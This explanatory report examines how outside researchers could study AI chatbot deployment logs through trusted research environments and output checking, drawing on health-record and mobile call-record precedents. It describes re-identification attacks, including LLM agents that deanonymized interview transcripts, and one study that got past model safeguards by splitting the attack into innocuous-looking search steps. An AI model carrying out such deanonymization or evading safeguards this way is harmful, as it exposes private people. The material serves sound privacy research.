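# Giving Outside Researchers Access to AI Deployment Logs Through Secure Research Environments and Output Checking

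## Deployment logs, research enclaves and output checking

A deployment log is the stored record of real users' exchanges with an AI system, together with details such as the time, account, product and model version. The companies that build the systems hold these logs, and outside researchers who want to know how people use AI, or how it fails them, usually cannot access them. One legitimate reason is that people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages.

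Some health services, statistical offices and mobile operators let outsiders study records that are just as private as AI deployment logs. Many use a trusted research environment (TRE), a controlled computing environment where approved researchers analyse sensitive records that never leave it. Researchers can take out only their results, usually tables or graphs. Every result first goes through output checking, a review to see whether it reveals something about a person or small group.

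### What a log contains, and what only a log can show

A log mainly records the conversation, including the user's prompts, any attached files or images, and the system's replies. If the system can use tools, the log may also include its tool calls, such as searches and computer commands, and their results. Logs also contain metadata. *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), a report for the US nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, lists timestamps, session identifiers, model versions, error logs, refusals and policy violations, as well as what the user did next, such as regenerating or flagging a reply. Logs can also contain account identifiers, device details and location, but Nicholas leaves these out of the discussion of researcher access because they make it too easy to identify the user.

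A log records nothing after the conversation ends. Nicholas gives the example of a user who asks for an email chasing an unpaid bill. The user may have a client who is late in paying or may be running a phishing scam, and the text is the same either way.

Even so, deployment logs are the only good source of evidence on some safety questions, such as how often a harm occurs. In red-teaming, testers who try to make a system misbehave can find that a chatbot will give false voting information, but they can't tell how many voters asked. In 2024 the AI Democracy Project found errors of this kind in leading chatbots, and shortly afterwards, as Nicholas recounts, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering questions about elections. Without data on real election questions, nobody outside Google could tell whether this spared people a lot of false information or cut them off from a lot of true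 information.

Logs also show failures that testing missed, since testers look only for what they have thought of. Anthropic, which builds the Claude models, says on its *Societal Impacts* pages that even after testing, it remains hard to know what people do with a model because of the scale and variety of possible uses.

Some organised misuse is visible only to someone who can look across accounts. One request for a product review looks harmless, but the same request from two hundred accounts in one afternoon does not. *Clio*, by Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, describes a system in which a model groups similar conversations and summarises each group. Tamkin and colleagues used the system, since renamed Anthropic Insights, to find coordinated attempts to abuse Claude and to watch for unexpected problems when new capabilities launched.

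Outside researchers can use substitutes for deployment logs. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) lists two: the analyses that labs publish, which often address the lab's own questions, and public collections of chats, which lean towards casual use. Users can also donate their chat histories, but scammers are unlikely to do so, and Nicholas warns that people with the interest and skill to donate may not resemble other users.

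### One researcher, from application to released table

For *Next-Generation Capabilities in Trusted Research Environments*, Kavianpour, Sutherland and colleagues (2022) interviewed 22 people who run trusted research environments (TREs). The paper gives the example of a researcher who has the ages, medicines and hospital admissions of 5,000 people and wants to know whether over-60s on a certain drug go into hospital with heart problems less often. Suppose she does the work in OpenSAFELY, a TRE for family doctors' records that a team at the University of Oxford built and NHS England oversees.

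A researcher who wants to use OpenSAFELY needs ethics approval and NHS England's approval for her project, so her proposal must show a likely public benefit. OpenSAFELY's staff check, as far as they can, that she is trustworthy. She trains in disclosure checking, and an experienced user helps her through the first project.

The researcher then writes her analysis code using dummy data from the platform, which has the same structure as the real records but contains no patient data. Once her code runs from start to finish, the platform packages it, sends it to the data centre where the real records are stored, and runs it there. A public log shows who ran what, and when. Her code also becomes public, normally when she publishes her results.

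The researcher's results appear in Airlock, a viewing tool inside the secure environment. She can see her table there but cannot yet take it out. She checks it for anything that might reveal a person, then fills in a form explaining what each file shows and what she has done to protect people's privacy. Two output checkers, who have passed an exam in output checking, review the same files and grade each as approved, approved subject to change, or rejected. Like her, they do not see the patients' records. If one row of her table covers only three people over 90, a checker may well ask her to merge it with the row above and resubmit. Once both checkers approve the table, she can take it out. Most requests take less than a week.

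OpenSAFELY is stricter than most trusted research environments (TREs), which let researchers work directly on de-identified records with a statistics package and apply controls when they want to take anything out. Direct access may matter little for a drug study, but it could matter a great deal to someone auditing conversations, who may not know what to count until they have read some.

People do most of the checking under either design. Kavianpour and colleagues report that none of the 22 interviewees thought software could replace human checkers, although eight were willing to use more of it once it matured.

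### The Five Safes

TREs commonly organise their controls by the Five Safes, a framework for judging data access by its projects, people, data, settings and outputs. Felix Ritchie devised it at the UK's Office for National Statistics in the 2000s. The questions below follow the *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control for Outputs* (Griffiths, Greci and colleagues, 2019), a manual by and for people who check results. In the handbook, statistical disclosure control means the rules and methods used to judge and reduce what a published result reveals about individuals. The examples come from OpenSAFELY, except the one for data, which Kavianpour and colleagues describe.

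| Safe | What the data holder asks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | Is this research, and does the public gain from it? | The proposal for the heart-drug study has to show a likely public benefit. |
| People | Do the researchers have the right skills and motives? | New users complete training in disclosure checking before they start. |
| Data | How much could these records reveal about one individual? | Staff replace a date of birth with a year of birth. |
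| Settings | Does the place of work protect the records? | The code travels to the records, and the records stay where they are. |
| Outputs | Could someone use the result to identify a person or learn a secret? | Two checkers grade every file before it leaves. |

The data holder is the body that collected the records and controls access to them. It also decides what counts as safe under each heading, because the framework sets no minimum standard. A data breach at UK Biobank, a British health study with 500,000 volunteers, shows how much one of these decisions can matter. Its report on the breach (UK Biobank, 2026) lists de-identified data, approved projects, vetted researchers and a contract with strict security terms. Under safe outputs, it lists a review of researchers' publications. UK Biobank did not screen the files that researchers downloaded from its platform, although its policy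 forbade them to download participants' records.

In April 2026, such records were offered for sale in three listings on a Chinese marketplace. In two cases, someone who was not registered on the approved project had gained access through a colleague's account. The check on who could use the data had therefore failed, and there was no check on outputs as a backup. UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data.

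UK Biobank shut the platform to everyone. *UKB-RAP* (Collins, 2026), a notice to researchers, set out a phased reopening with no downloads of results at first, then limited manual checking, then an automated system by early 2027. A UK Biobank training officer was due to brief researchers on 16 December about the reopening, according to the University of Manchester's event notice, *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026). The delay is partly due to the volume of results, which UK Biobank estimates would take more than 80 full-time staff to check by hand.

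### Why removing names is not enough

The records in those listings were de-identified, meaning stripped of direct identifiers such as names and numbers. UK Biobank treated this as a mitigating factor when it assessed the damage. OpenSAFELY's developers give it much less weight. They call the process pseudonymisation and write that it is necessary but "not a sufficient safeguard on its own". It may stop a researcher from accidentally noticing an acquaintance's details, but it does very little to stop someone who searches for a person deliberately. For example, someone misusing a full set of NHS records could search for details about a celebrity that are already in the press, find the one record that matches, and read the rest of the celebrity's medical history. The developers therefore treat pseudonymised records as if they could still identify people, and rely on the closed environment,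 the public logs and the checkers.

The Next Web reports that a Guardian journalist found one UK Biobank volunteer's hospital diagnoses using only a month and year of birth and the details of a major operation. UK Biobank maintains that, as far as it knows, nobody has identified a participant without the participant's cooperation, which is compatible with that report. Re-identification, or working out whom a de-identified record or published result is about, takes some background knowledge, and a relative, an employer or a former spouse has plenty of it.

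Conversations give a searcher more information, though some of the clearest evidence concerns traits rather than names. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the full ChatGPT histories of 1,057 consenting users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages that a classifier had flagged as stating the user's age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then asked an open-weight model to infer age bracket, gender and country from the rest. The model's weighted F1, an accuracy score where 1 is perfect, was 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. It misclassified half of the women as men and put nobody aged 45 or above in the right age bracket. A fairly accurate guess at a user's country doesn't identify them, but it reduces the number of people they could be, and it remains possible after the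 kind of cleaning that data holders commonly rely on.

Developers seem to know that cleaning logs may not remove all sensitive information. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) reports that OpenAI has outside contractors read anonymised ChatGPT conversations to evaluate its models, and that the company acknowledges some sensitive information may remain visible. Microsoft used more safeguards for *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of Bing Copilot conversations. Automatic filters removed phone numbers, email addresses and similar details before the researchers received the data. The researchers still kept the data in access-controlled storage, analysed files that held only classifier outputs and metrics, and reported only aggregates over more than 200 users. This is close to a trusted research environment (TRE), except that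 Microsoft was approving research on its own product.

### What a result can disclose

Results can expose people even when the records themselves are out of reach. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) defines these harms for chat data, and its definitions match what checkers of medical tables look for.

Identity disclosure links an identifiable person to a record or a result, as when a published summary shows that a particular named person used Claude to discuss their bankruptcy. Attribute disclosure gives away something private and sensitive about a person whom a reader can identify, even if nothing in the release spells it out: from a summary of questions about drug doses and time off work, a reader works out that a certain local politician is seriously ill. Small-group disclosure pins a fact on the members of a small, recognisable group,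 as when a description of chats about marriage trouble can only refer to one local congregation. (Anthropic adds disclosures about organisations, such as a company's unannounced product plans, which it treats as a matter of commercial confidentiality.)

A finding can concern a sensitive topic without disclosing anything about an individual. The finding that some Claude users are job hunting, for example, is about millions of people and identifies none of them. There is no fixed group size below which a finding becomes a disclosure, because the threshold depends on how sensitive the information is. Anthropic compares narrowing a finding to twenty real people who like swimming with narrowing one to twenty who want advice on ending a relationship. Griffiths and colleagues reason similarly about cancer statistics. A count of two or three cases for the whole UK is often safe to publish, but the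 same count for the City of London, where few people live, might let neighbours recognise a patient. They also acknowledge that checking lowers the risk without removing it, which would require releasing nothing.

### From tables to conversations

Secure research environments and output checking were built for tables about patients and phone users, and it is unclear whether they can also serve people who audit conversations. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists outside access to user logs as an unsolved problem and suggests looking to health care, particularly OpenSAFELY, for solutions. Mobile operators' call detail records are another precedent. They show who contacted whom, when and through which tower, but not the content. In 2026 Anthropic ran a pilot in which three outside groups studied Claude conversations without reading any of them.

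The vetting of projects and people should carry over to deployment logs without much trouble. The text itself is more likely to cause difficulties. UK Biobank withholds the free-text fields of clinical notes from researchers because they can identify people indirectly, and chat logs are almost entirely free text. The handbook by Griffiths and colleagues covers only statistical results, but a study of conversations may well produce a written description of how users got a model to misbehave. Threshold rules, which withhold any count or group smaller than a set minimum, will also tend to hide the rare and serious events that auditors look for. Finally, unlike NHS England, which does not make the heart drug in the example, an AI developer has an interest in the findings because it makes the model being audited, and it also controls the release of the results.

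## How mobile operators let outsiders study call records

A mobile operator creates a call detail record (CDR) whenever a subscriber makes or receives a call, sends or receives a text, or uses mobile data. Operators keep these records mainly for billing. According to *Understanding CDR aggregates*, a guide from Flowminder, a non-profit that analyses such data, each record contains the origin, destination and duration of the call or session, and the identifier of the cell tower that routed it. The operator knows where its towers are, so each record also shows roughly where the subscriber was at the time. A year of CDRs shows in fair detail where someone went and whom they contacted.

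Outsiders mostly want call records to learn where people went. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, researchers used phone records to estimate where people leaving Port-au-Prince had gone. *Mobile data for humanitarian action* (Colquhoun, Lozano and colleagues, 2026), a report for the operators' trade body, the GSMA, describes this as one of the first large demonstrations of the method. Epidemiologists have since used call records to model how travel spreads malaria, cholera and Ebola.

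### One analysis, from call records to a table

Suppose a health ministry wants to know how many people moved between three districts from March to April, so it can send vaccines to the right places. Its analyst uses FlowKit, Flowminder's open-source software for call records. *FlowKit* (Harrison, 2022) describes how the software works.

The operator installs FlowKit on a server inside its own firewall. Before any records go in, the operator replaces each phone number with a pseudonym, so a leak would not expose the numbers. FlowKit loads new records automatically, checks them for faults that could distort the results, and stores them in standard tables of events, cells and areas.

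The analyst works remotely and never sees individual call records. An administrator authorizes her to request certain kinds of aggregate data. She then sends a query over the internet with an access token, choosing one of FlowKit's built-in methods and specifying the areas and dates. FlowKit runs the query on the operator's server and logs the transaction for auditors.

To answer this query, the software first assigns each tower to a district. It then works out where each subscriber lived in each month. Flowminder's usual definition of home is the place where someone most often used the phone for the last time in the day, over a four-week period. A person who works in Harbour district but makes most of her last calls of the evening in Valley district therefore counts as living in Valley. Finally, the software counts how many subscribers had each combination of March home and April home. Suppose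 it gets these numbers:

| Home in March | Home in April | Subscribers counted | What leaves the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour | Valley | 312 | 312 |
| Harbour | Ridge | 15 | Row removed |
| Valley | Harbour | 468 | 468 |
| Valley | Ridge | 16 | 16 |
| Ridge | Harbour | 9 | Row removed |
| Ridge | Valley | 74 | 74 |

FlowKit removes every row that covers 15 or fewer subscribers, so the smallest count that can leave is 16. The nine people who left Ridge for Harbour might be two families, and their old neighbours could recognise them. (Flowminder's guide gives the rule slightly differently, as a minimum group of 15, which would let the second row through.)

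Even with the threshold, the operator can reveal the missing rows by releasing other figures. If it also published the total number of people who left Harbour for the other two districts, 327, anyone could subtract 312 to recover the missing 15, a method statisticians call differencing.

The threshold also limits how much detail the analyst can get. Suppose she splits Valley into 20 villages and April into four weeks. The 312 people who moved there from Harbour would then be spread over 80 combinations of village and week, an average of about four each, and FlowKit would remove nearly all of those counts. Flowminder therefore recommends using the coarsest areas and periods that still answer the question.

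The table covers only one operator's subscribers, but the ministry needs figures for the whole population. Children, older people and some groups of women own fewer phones, while other people carry several SIM cards. Colquhoun and colleagues report that analysts in Ghana correct for this with census data and a 2022 household survey. They correct the aggregates, so they don't need anyone's individual records.

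### Four models of access

FlowKit is one of several ways to give outsiders access to call records. *On the privacy-conscientious use of mobile phone data* (de Montjoye, Gambs and colleagues, 2018) compared four. Its 21 authors included staff of Orange, Telenor and Vodafone, academics, UN employees and Flowminder researchers, so the paper is close to a joint position of the people who were doing this work.

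| Model | What the outsider gets | Main privacy threat | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited release | An altered copy of the records, under contract | Someone matches the copy with other location data and identifies people | Early exploration by a fairly small group of moderately trusted researchers |
| Pre-computed indicators and synthetic data | Finished statistics, or artificial records with similar properties | The figures expose or stigmatise a group | Open publication of well-established measures |
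| Remote access | A workspace on the operator's premises, from which only aggregates leave | A user looks up one particular person | A few highly trusted researchers who need recent data |
| Question-and-answer | Answers to questions written as code | Someone breaks into the server | Larger numbers of users with more standard questions |

Remote access is essentially a trusted research environment (TRE). Flowminder used it after the Nepal earthquake, when a few registered researchers analysed pseudonymised records on a remote system. Under the narrower question-and-answer model, a user might ask how many people travelled from city A to city B between two dates and receive the answer 3,159. Because all questions use the same format, the operator can automatically check that enough people contributed to each answer, add noise, and log the code and its settings.

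Limited release depends entirely on how well the operator alters the records, which it must do before it knows how researchers will want to use them. The operator can't retrieve a copy once it has been released, but with remote access or question-and-answer, it can shut down the system when something goes wrong.

Eight years later, Colquhoun and colleagues found that operators rarely release records directly, and that those who do typically give them to trusted academic partners. They add a model stricter than remote access, in which the operator's own staff run the analysis and hand over the aggregates. *Mobile phone data for public health* (Buckee and Engø-Monsen, 2016) describes how Harvard epidemiologists studied the way travel spread dengue in Pakistan. Employees of Telenor Pakistan processed the raw records and replaced the SIM identifiers with scrambled codes. Telenor's research arm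 then counted the subscribers at each tower per day and the moves between towers, and gave the Harvard team only those counts. This protects the records very well, but the operator needs analysts to spare, and the outsiders have to trust their counts.

### OPAL: certified code on the operator's servers

OPAL (Open Algorithms) was an attempt to turn question-and-answer access into a public service. Its founders were Orange, Telefónica, the MIT Media Lab, Imperial College London, the World Economic Forum and the non-profit Data-Pop Alliance. In November 2017, de Cordes, de Montjoye and Smoreda summarised the principle in *OPAL* as sending the code to the data. A researcher would choose an algorithm from a library, adjust it to her question and run it on the operator's pseudonymised records. She might count rush-hour journeys within the city to study a new bridge, or movements between the worst-affected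 regions to study malaria.

If the library had nothing suitable, a user could write a new algorithm, which then had to pass three reviews. Other scientists assessed the method. Technicians checked the code automatically and manually to certify its performance and its compliance with the privacy requirements. Then a local governance body, with lawyers, members of civil society and representatives of the operator, considered what the user planned to do with the results. De Cordes and colleagues thought the last review necessary because technical protections cover only individuals, and a map of where an ethnic minority gathers may endanger the whole group without identifying anyone.

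The platform also protected customers by running each algorithm on one customer's records at a time, with a new pseudonym for every run. It then combined the individual results and checked the total. This left fewer ways to single anyone out, because an algorithm could not access two customers' records together or link a customer's records across runs.

OPAL started with 1.5 million euros from the French Development Agency and two pilots, one with Orange's subsidiary Sonatel in Senegal and one with Telefónica in Colombia. Both countries' national statistical offices took part. Jain, one of the builders, writes that partners helped deploy the platform in both countries. The paper *OPAL* (Oehmichen, Jain and colleagues, 2019) presents the platform's design and tests of how well it scaled.

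*The open algorithms (OPAL) project* (Digital Watch, 2018) reports on a conference session that October, where Telefónica demonstrated a live server in Colombia. The server ran two algorithms, one that estimated where people lived and one that counted the people present in an area. Users could choose the area and period and download the results, including a table of movements between places. Public agencies could query the server for free. Colombia's statistical office had used phone data to fit its census visits around people's daily routines, but its representative still described the use of OPAL for statistics as experimental.

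The founders had planned to expand from 2020. Instead, early that year, they asked Flowminder to take over the work with mobile operators, and Flowminder continued it using FlowKit. The paper does not explain why the founders handed the work over. It does say that routine use of call records is generally prevented by complicated legal approval, and by operators lacking the staff to process the data and a financial reason to continue. A better query system would not have solved any of these problems.

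Data-Pop Alliance has kept the OPAL name for newer projects in Senegal. The World Food Programme gave it $130,000 for a platform on floods and migration. The platform was to use Sonatel's call records, among other data, and launch by the end of 2024. Data-Pop Alliance's *OPAL for Public Data and Good* describes a flood platform that draws on satellite images, community reports and unspecified other datasets, but does not mention call records.

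### What operators ran in 2025 and 2026

The longest-running FlowKit partnership that Colquhoun and colleagues examine is in Ghana, where Flowminder has worked with the national statistical service and the operator now called Telecel Ghana since 2018. The call records stay on a server behind Telecel's firewall. In 2025 the partners used the records to estimate how many people had fled violence in two areas of the country.

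In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Flowminder produces monthly population and movement estimates for 380 health zones, which officials use to plan childhood vaccination. *Mobile Phone Data Helps Track the Ebola Outbreak in the DRC* (Walsh, 2026) reported in September that Flowminder and the World Health Organization were using records from the operator Vodacom to predict where Ebola might spread next.

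These arrangements can be fragile. In Haiti, the operator Digicel's records stopped arriving in June 2025, according to Flowminder's *Haiti, we're back !*, and there are no estimates for June to October of that year. The service is running again, with funding for 12 months. Flowminder says that uploads to "our servers" stopped, so it is unclear whether Digicel's records stay on Digicel's premises, as the FlowKit design intends. An earlier plan to split the running costs between aid organisations was hard to sustain because donors preferred to make one-off contributions and give the results to everyone.

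Other operators use different systems. In the Philippines, Globe Telecom supplies a UN-led platform that updates its maps of population movement every day, whether or not there is a disaster. Aid agencies used it in six emergencies in 2025. Telefónica Chile sends researchers at the Universidad del Desarrollo about 170 million records a day, with scrambled identifiers and locations at the level of the antenna. Colquhoun and colleagues call these records aggregated, but a table of counts would not need identifiers, so the researchers can probably follow a single subscriber. This arrangement is much closer to limited release than to FlowKit. It has lasted ten years, relying on one trusted relationship and a legal and ethical review of each new project.

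Governments are also becoming more involved. The World Bank's *Putting Mobile Phone Data to Work for Policy* counts 24 countries in a programme to build phone data into national statistics. In Kazakhstan, phone data showed 2.4 times as many visitors to one resort area as the official figures. The World Bank reports that a parliamentary decree then required every operator to share data with the statistics bureau from 2026. In The Gambia, the statistical office obtained access through the telecoms regulator, according to the World Bank's *From pilots to policy*.

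The negotiations usually take longer than the technical work. Colquhoun and colleagues estimate that negotiations take 12 to 18 months, and found that attempts to start a partnership during a crisis rarely succeed.

### How an attacker could still identify people

The best-known evidence against sharing call records is *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), by de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues. They used fifteen months of records for 1.5 million people, with locations by antenna and times by the hour. They picked a few places and times at random from each person's records and checked how many people in the dataset matched all of them. With four such pairs of place and time, 95% of people were the only match.

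Even if only one record matches a person's movements, an attacker who wants to identify that record still has to find out where the person was on four occasions, perhaps from social media posts or travel plans. *Enabling Humanitarian Use of Mobile Phone Data* (de Montjoye, Kendall and Kerry, 2014) points out that this is feasible for one person but much harder for a large part of a dataset, because the attacker would need similar information about each person.

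The same paper proposed a way to keep releasing records and calculated the remaining risk. The operator would group antennas into regions of about 17 and time into 12-hour blocks. An attacker who knew four of a target's points in a month would then have a roughly 20% chance of singling out the target, or 55% with ten points. Each month the operator would also release records for only a random 5% of subscribers, under new identifiers. Over a year, the chance that a given person appears at least once is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%.

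On these figures, an attacker who knows four points in every month has roughly a 1% chance of success in any one month (5% of 20%), and about an 11% chance over the year. With ten points a month, the yearly chance is about 28%. A successful attacker would usually get only one month of the target's movements, in fairly blurred form. This risk may be acceptable for a contract with a few research teams during an epidemic, but it is far too high for open publication. By 2018, de Montjoye and colleagues had concluded that such alterations were increasingly insufficient by themselves, and that blurring the data more heavily made it less useful while doing little to prevent re-identification.

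Aggregates avoid this attack because they contain no individual paths to match, but under some conditions an attacker can reconstruct the paths. Suppose an operator publishes the number of phones at every tower every half hour, without removing any counts. Hardly anyone moves in the middle of the night, so the people at a tower at 3:00 a.m. are almost certainly still there at 3:30. During the day, most people are at or near where they were half an hour earlier. A program can use these patterns to link the counts into the most plausible set of paths, then connect the paths from different days by matching people's routines. *Trajectory Recovery from Ash* (Xu et al., 2017) did this with data from a mobile app and a phone network, and recovered individual paths with an accuracy of 73 to 91%. The paths have no names attached, but an attacker who knows four points on a person's path can often identify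 which path is theirs.

This attack requires counts for small areas at short intervals, including very small counts. An attacker can link almost nothing in a monthly table that covers three districts and leaves out rows with small counts.

Membership inference, in which an attacker tries to learn only whether a certain person is among those counted, is harder to rule out. In *Knock Knock, Who's There?*, Pyrgelis, Troncoso and De Cristofaro (2018) trained a classifier on sets of counts that did or did not include the target, then tested it on sets it had not seen. They used public transport journeys in London and taxi movements in San Francisco. The attack could be very effective, depending on what the attacker already knew, how many people the counts covered and for how long. They also tried differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee, usually met by adding random noise, that limits how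 much one person's data can change a result. This weakened the attack but made the counts considerably less useful.

The original attack had to be trained on records of real people's movements, which few attackers would have. Guan, Guépin and colleagues (2024), in *A Zero Auxiliary Knowledge Membership Inference Attack on Aggregate Location Data*, replaced these records with artificial movements generated from the published counts, and the attack still worked in many cases where small counts had been removed. Learning that a person is in the table matters little if it covers all of an operator's five million subscribers, but a great deal if it covers only visitors to an HIV clinic.

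### What operators changed

Operators have mostly responded by keeping the records in-house. Orange gave selected teams altered copies of its data for research competitions in 2012 and 2014, but such releases are now rare. Several operators also change subscribers' pseudonyms regularly, in some cases every day, so that nobody who sees the records can follow one subscriber for long.

Pseudonyms that change daily cause trouble for statisticians, who need several months of movements to work out where someone lives. *A proof-of-concept solution for the secure private processing*, by Ricciato, Siil and colleagues, describes a prototype that Eurostat (the EU's statistical office) and the Estonian company Cybernetica built in 2020 and 2021 to address this problem. It uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that runs only approved code and hides its working data from the rest of the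 machine. Only the enclave can link a person's pseudonyms from one day to the next, and it removes small counts before releasing the final statistics.

The approval process may be more relevant to AI developers than the hardware is. Code can run in the enclave only after the operator, the statistical office and an external auditor have all signed it. The statistical office can check that the code implements its method, the operator can check that it reveals no business secrets, and the auditor can check that the threshold is high enough. All three can inspect the logs afterwards. The prototype processed three months of data for 100 million simulated subscribers within hours, but it was not tested on a real operator's records.

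These changes address the 2013 study better than they address the attacks on aggregates. For published tables, Flowminder still relies on coarse areas and a threshold of 15, and it says in its guide that the aggregates "cannot be used to re-identify an individual". That is probably fair for a monthly table of districts, but it is too strong as a general claim about aggregates. Colquhoun and colleagues, by contrast, acknowledge that some risk remains even after aggregation. They also report that researchers tested differential privacy on hypothetical disasters in Afghanistan and Rwanda and found that officials could still make informed decisions with the noisier figures.

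### Why aggregates are enough for most users

Operators can keep the records to themselves because most outsiders don't need them. De Cordes and colleagues reviewed the research on mobile data and found that the statistics of most interest to researchers tended to be aggregates, such as flows between cities or communication between regions. A ministry planning vaccinations needs to know that 312 people moved to Valley, but it doesn't need their names or individual routes.

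Some uses do need data on individuals. Buckee and Engø-Monsen note that individual paths matter for a study of how commuting spreads dengue within a city. In Togo, a programme used phone records to decide which individuals should receive emergency cash, which it could not have done with district-level data. Such uses are a minority, and operators can consider them one at a time.

The uniform format of call records also helps. Every record has a time and a tower, and analysts need only a lookup table to match the tower to a district. They can therefore decide what to count before seeing any data, and one program can process every subscriber's records. Flowminder can use the same methods in Ghana and Haiti. The result is a table of numbers, and software can compare each number with 15.

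## Why conversations are harder to protect than location records

An AI developer can't simply copy FlowKit, because conversations have no equivalent of the cell tower column in phone records, which software can look up and count. Suppose a hospital pharmacist makes a few calls, sends some texts and talks to a chatbot three times in one day. In the morning she pastes in an email from her manager and asks for help replying. At lunch she asks about the side effects of fertility drugs. In the evening she has the chatbot edit her conference abstract.

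| | Her call records that day | Her chats that day |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 25 rows with the same few columns | Three stretches of free text, of any length, with files and replies |
| Direct identifiers | Phone numbers, always in the same columns | Her name in an email signature, her ward in the abstract |
| Sensitive facts | Implied: her phone used the tower beside a fertility clinic | Stated: she is having IVF and hasn't told her manager |
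| Other people | The numbers she called or texted | Her manager's name, her partner's diagnosis, a colleague's dosing error |
| Pasted documents | None | The manager's email and the unpublished abstract |
| Writing style | None | Her spelling, punctuation and tone in every message |

A phone operator can pseudonymise call records by scrambling the phone numbers, but an AI developer first has to find the identifying details, which could be anywhere in a chat. Messages also vary widely in length. For *SHARECHAT*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 conversations in 101 languages that users of five chatbots had shared through public links. Users' messages averaged 135 tokens (words or parts of words), but the standard deviation was 1,821, so some must have been far longer.

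In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) looked for personal details in 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats that people shared in return for free access to OpenAI's models. WildChat's curators had already run Presidio, Microsoft's open-source redaction tool, but a commercial detector still flagged something personal in over 70% of the conversations. That figure overstates the danger, since the detector flagged names in stories that may well be fictional and mistook bits of code for web addresses. However, it also found a real passport number and working credentials, such as access tokens for online services.

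Almost 15% of the WildChat conversations touched on a sensitive topic that such detectors don't look for, such as drug use or sexual preferences. GPT-4 assigned the topics, and its labels were right 87% of the time on average when checked by hand. WildChat users may not be typical, because some probably chose the service to hide what they were doing from OpenAI.

Many of the details concerned someone other than the user. One user pasted a recommendation letter with a student's courses and mark, and another pasted an email about the price a named business contact had accepted. These people may never have used a chatbot, and the user's consent doesn't cover them. Call records also involve a second person, but that person appears only as a number, which the operator can scramble.

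Some tracking companies may already hold data that could help them identify users in de-identified logs. Many chatbots give each conversation a title summarising the user's question. Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2027), in *Penny for Your Prompts*, audited 42 chatbot websites in May 2026 and found that 21 sent these titles to third-party trackers, while nine sent users' prompts word for word. Of the 13 general-purpose sites that leaked such content, 11 also leaked the user's email address. A tracking company could, in principle, use the titles to recognise some of the same conversations in a de-identified log, then use the email addresses to identify the users.

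### How text identifies people

In August 2006 the internet company AOL published a large set of its users' search queries, with numbers in place of usernames. Reporters soon identified one woman from her searches. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) lists the release among the incidents that showed the risk of identification. Tracing someone this way used to take hours of skilled work, which protected most people most of the time, but language models with web search now do it with little human effort.

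The best-studied recent case is a set of 1,250 interview transcripts that Anthropic published in December 2025 after redacting some details. An AI interviewer had asked professionals, including 125 scientists, how they used AI at work. It asked each scientist to describe a recent research project from the first idea to the final result, and an unusual project can identify a person almost as well as a name.

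In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) attacked the scientists' transcripts in two steps. A model first picked out the 24 interviews that mentioned published work. An agent then searched the web for publications matching each description, ranked them and gave reasons for and against each match. Li checked the strongest matches by hand and accepted six. Some of the works were theses, which have only one author. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. The models' safeguards did not prevent this, because Li split the attack into steps that looked like ordinary literature searches.

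Some interviewees had criticised colleagues, doubted their own technical skills or described uses of AI that their employer or a journal might forbid. Li told Anthropic the day after the release. Anthropic replied that participants had consented to publication of the raw transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". That is reasonable if participants understood what they had agreed to, but the same argument would not apply to deployment logs, whose users never agreed to publication.

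Later attacks on the same transcripts found more people. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on the transcripts of 33 scientists who had discussed past research. They judged that it had identified nine correctly and two wrongly. Wen and Li tried all 1,250 interviews. They ran the attack up to four times on each promising transcript and accepted a match only if the same person came up at least three times. This gave matches for 43 people, or 3.4% of the interviews. Nobody outside Anthropic has the true identities, so these identifications are careful guesses.

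Researchers can measure the accuracy of re-identification only on people whose identities they already know. Lermen and colleagues therefore took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked their LinkedIn profiles, summarised their posts, and removed names, handles and links. An agent with web search correctly identified 226 of them (67%) and named the wrong person for 25, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. In a separate test, the researchers matched forum accounts to a fixed set of LinkedIn profiles. When tuned so that 99% of its matches were right, the attack identified 45.1% of the users, compared with 0.1% for an older method that did not use language models.

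Wen and Li built 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people who had answered questions on Reddit under their own names. The five best setups each identified 47 to 48% of the people. For the six strongest setups, 89 to 97% of the answers that the models rated as high-confidence were right, so an attacker could run the attack on a whole dataset and keep only the reliable matches. Professors were the easiest to identify and actors the hardest, probably because a professor's employer, field and publications are online and together fit only one person.

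The rates of 67% and 48% are far too high to apply to ordinary users, because all the people studied had a public profile and the Hacker News users had written enough posts to fill one. The 3.4% rate comes from real interview transcripts and is probably a better starting point, although a chat about a headache or a school essay will usually reveal less about the user's career than those interviews did. But web search finds only people with an online presence, and a colleague could recognise the pharmacist from the dosing error alone.

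These attacks also need less preparation than an attack on call records. Four places and times are enough to single out most phone users, but the attacker has to learn them from another source. A conversation often contains the search terms the agent needs to identify the person.

### Recognising the same writer

Even a conversation that contains no useful search terms may resemble the user's other writing. *I Am No One* (2026), a paper on disguising authorship, describes a writer's style by sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI company could use this resemblance to recognise a known customer who had switched to an anonymous service.

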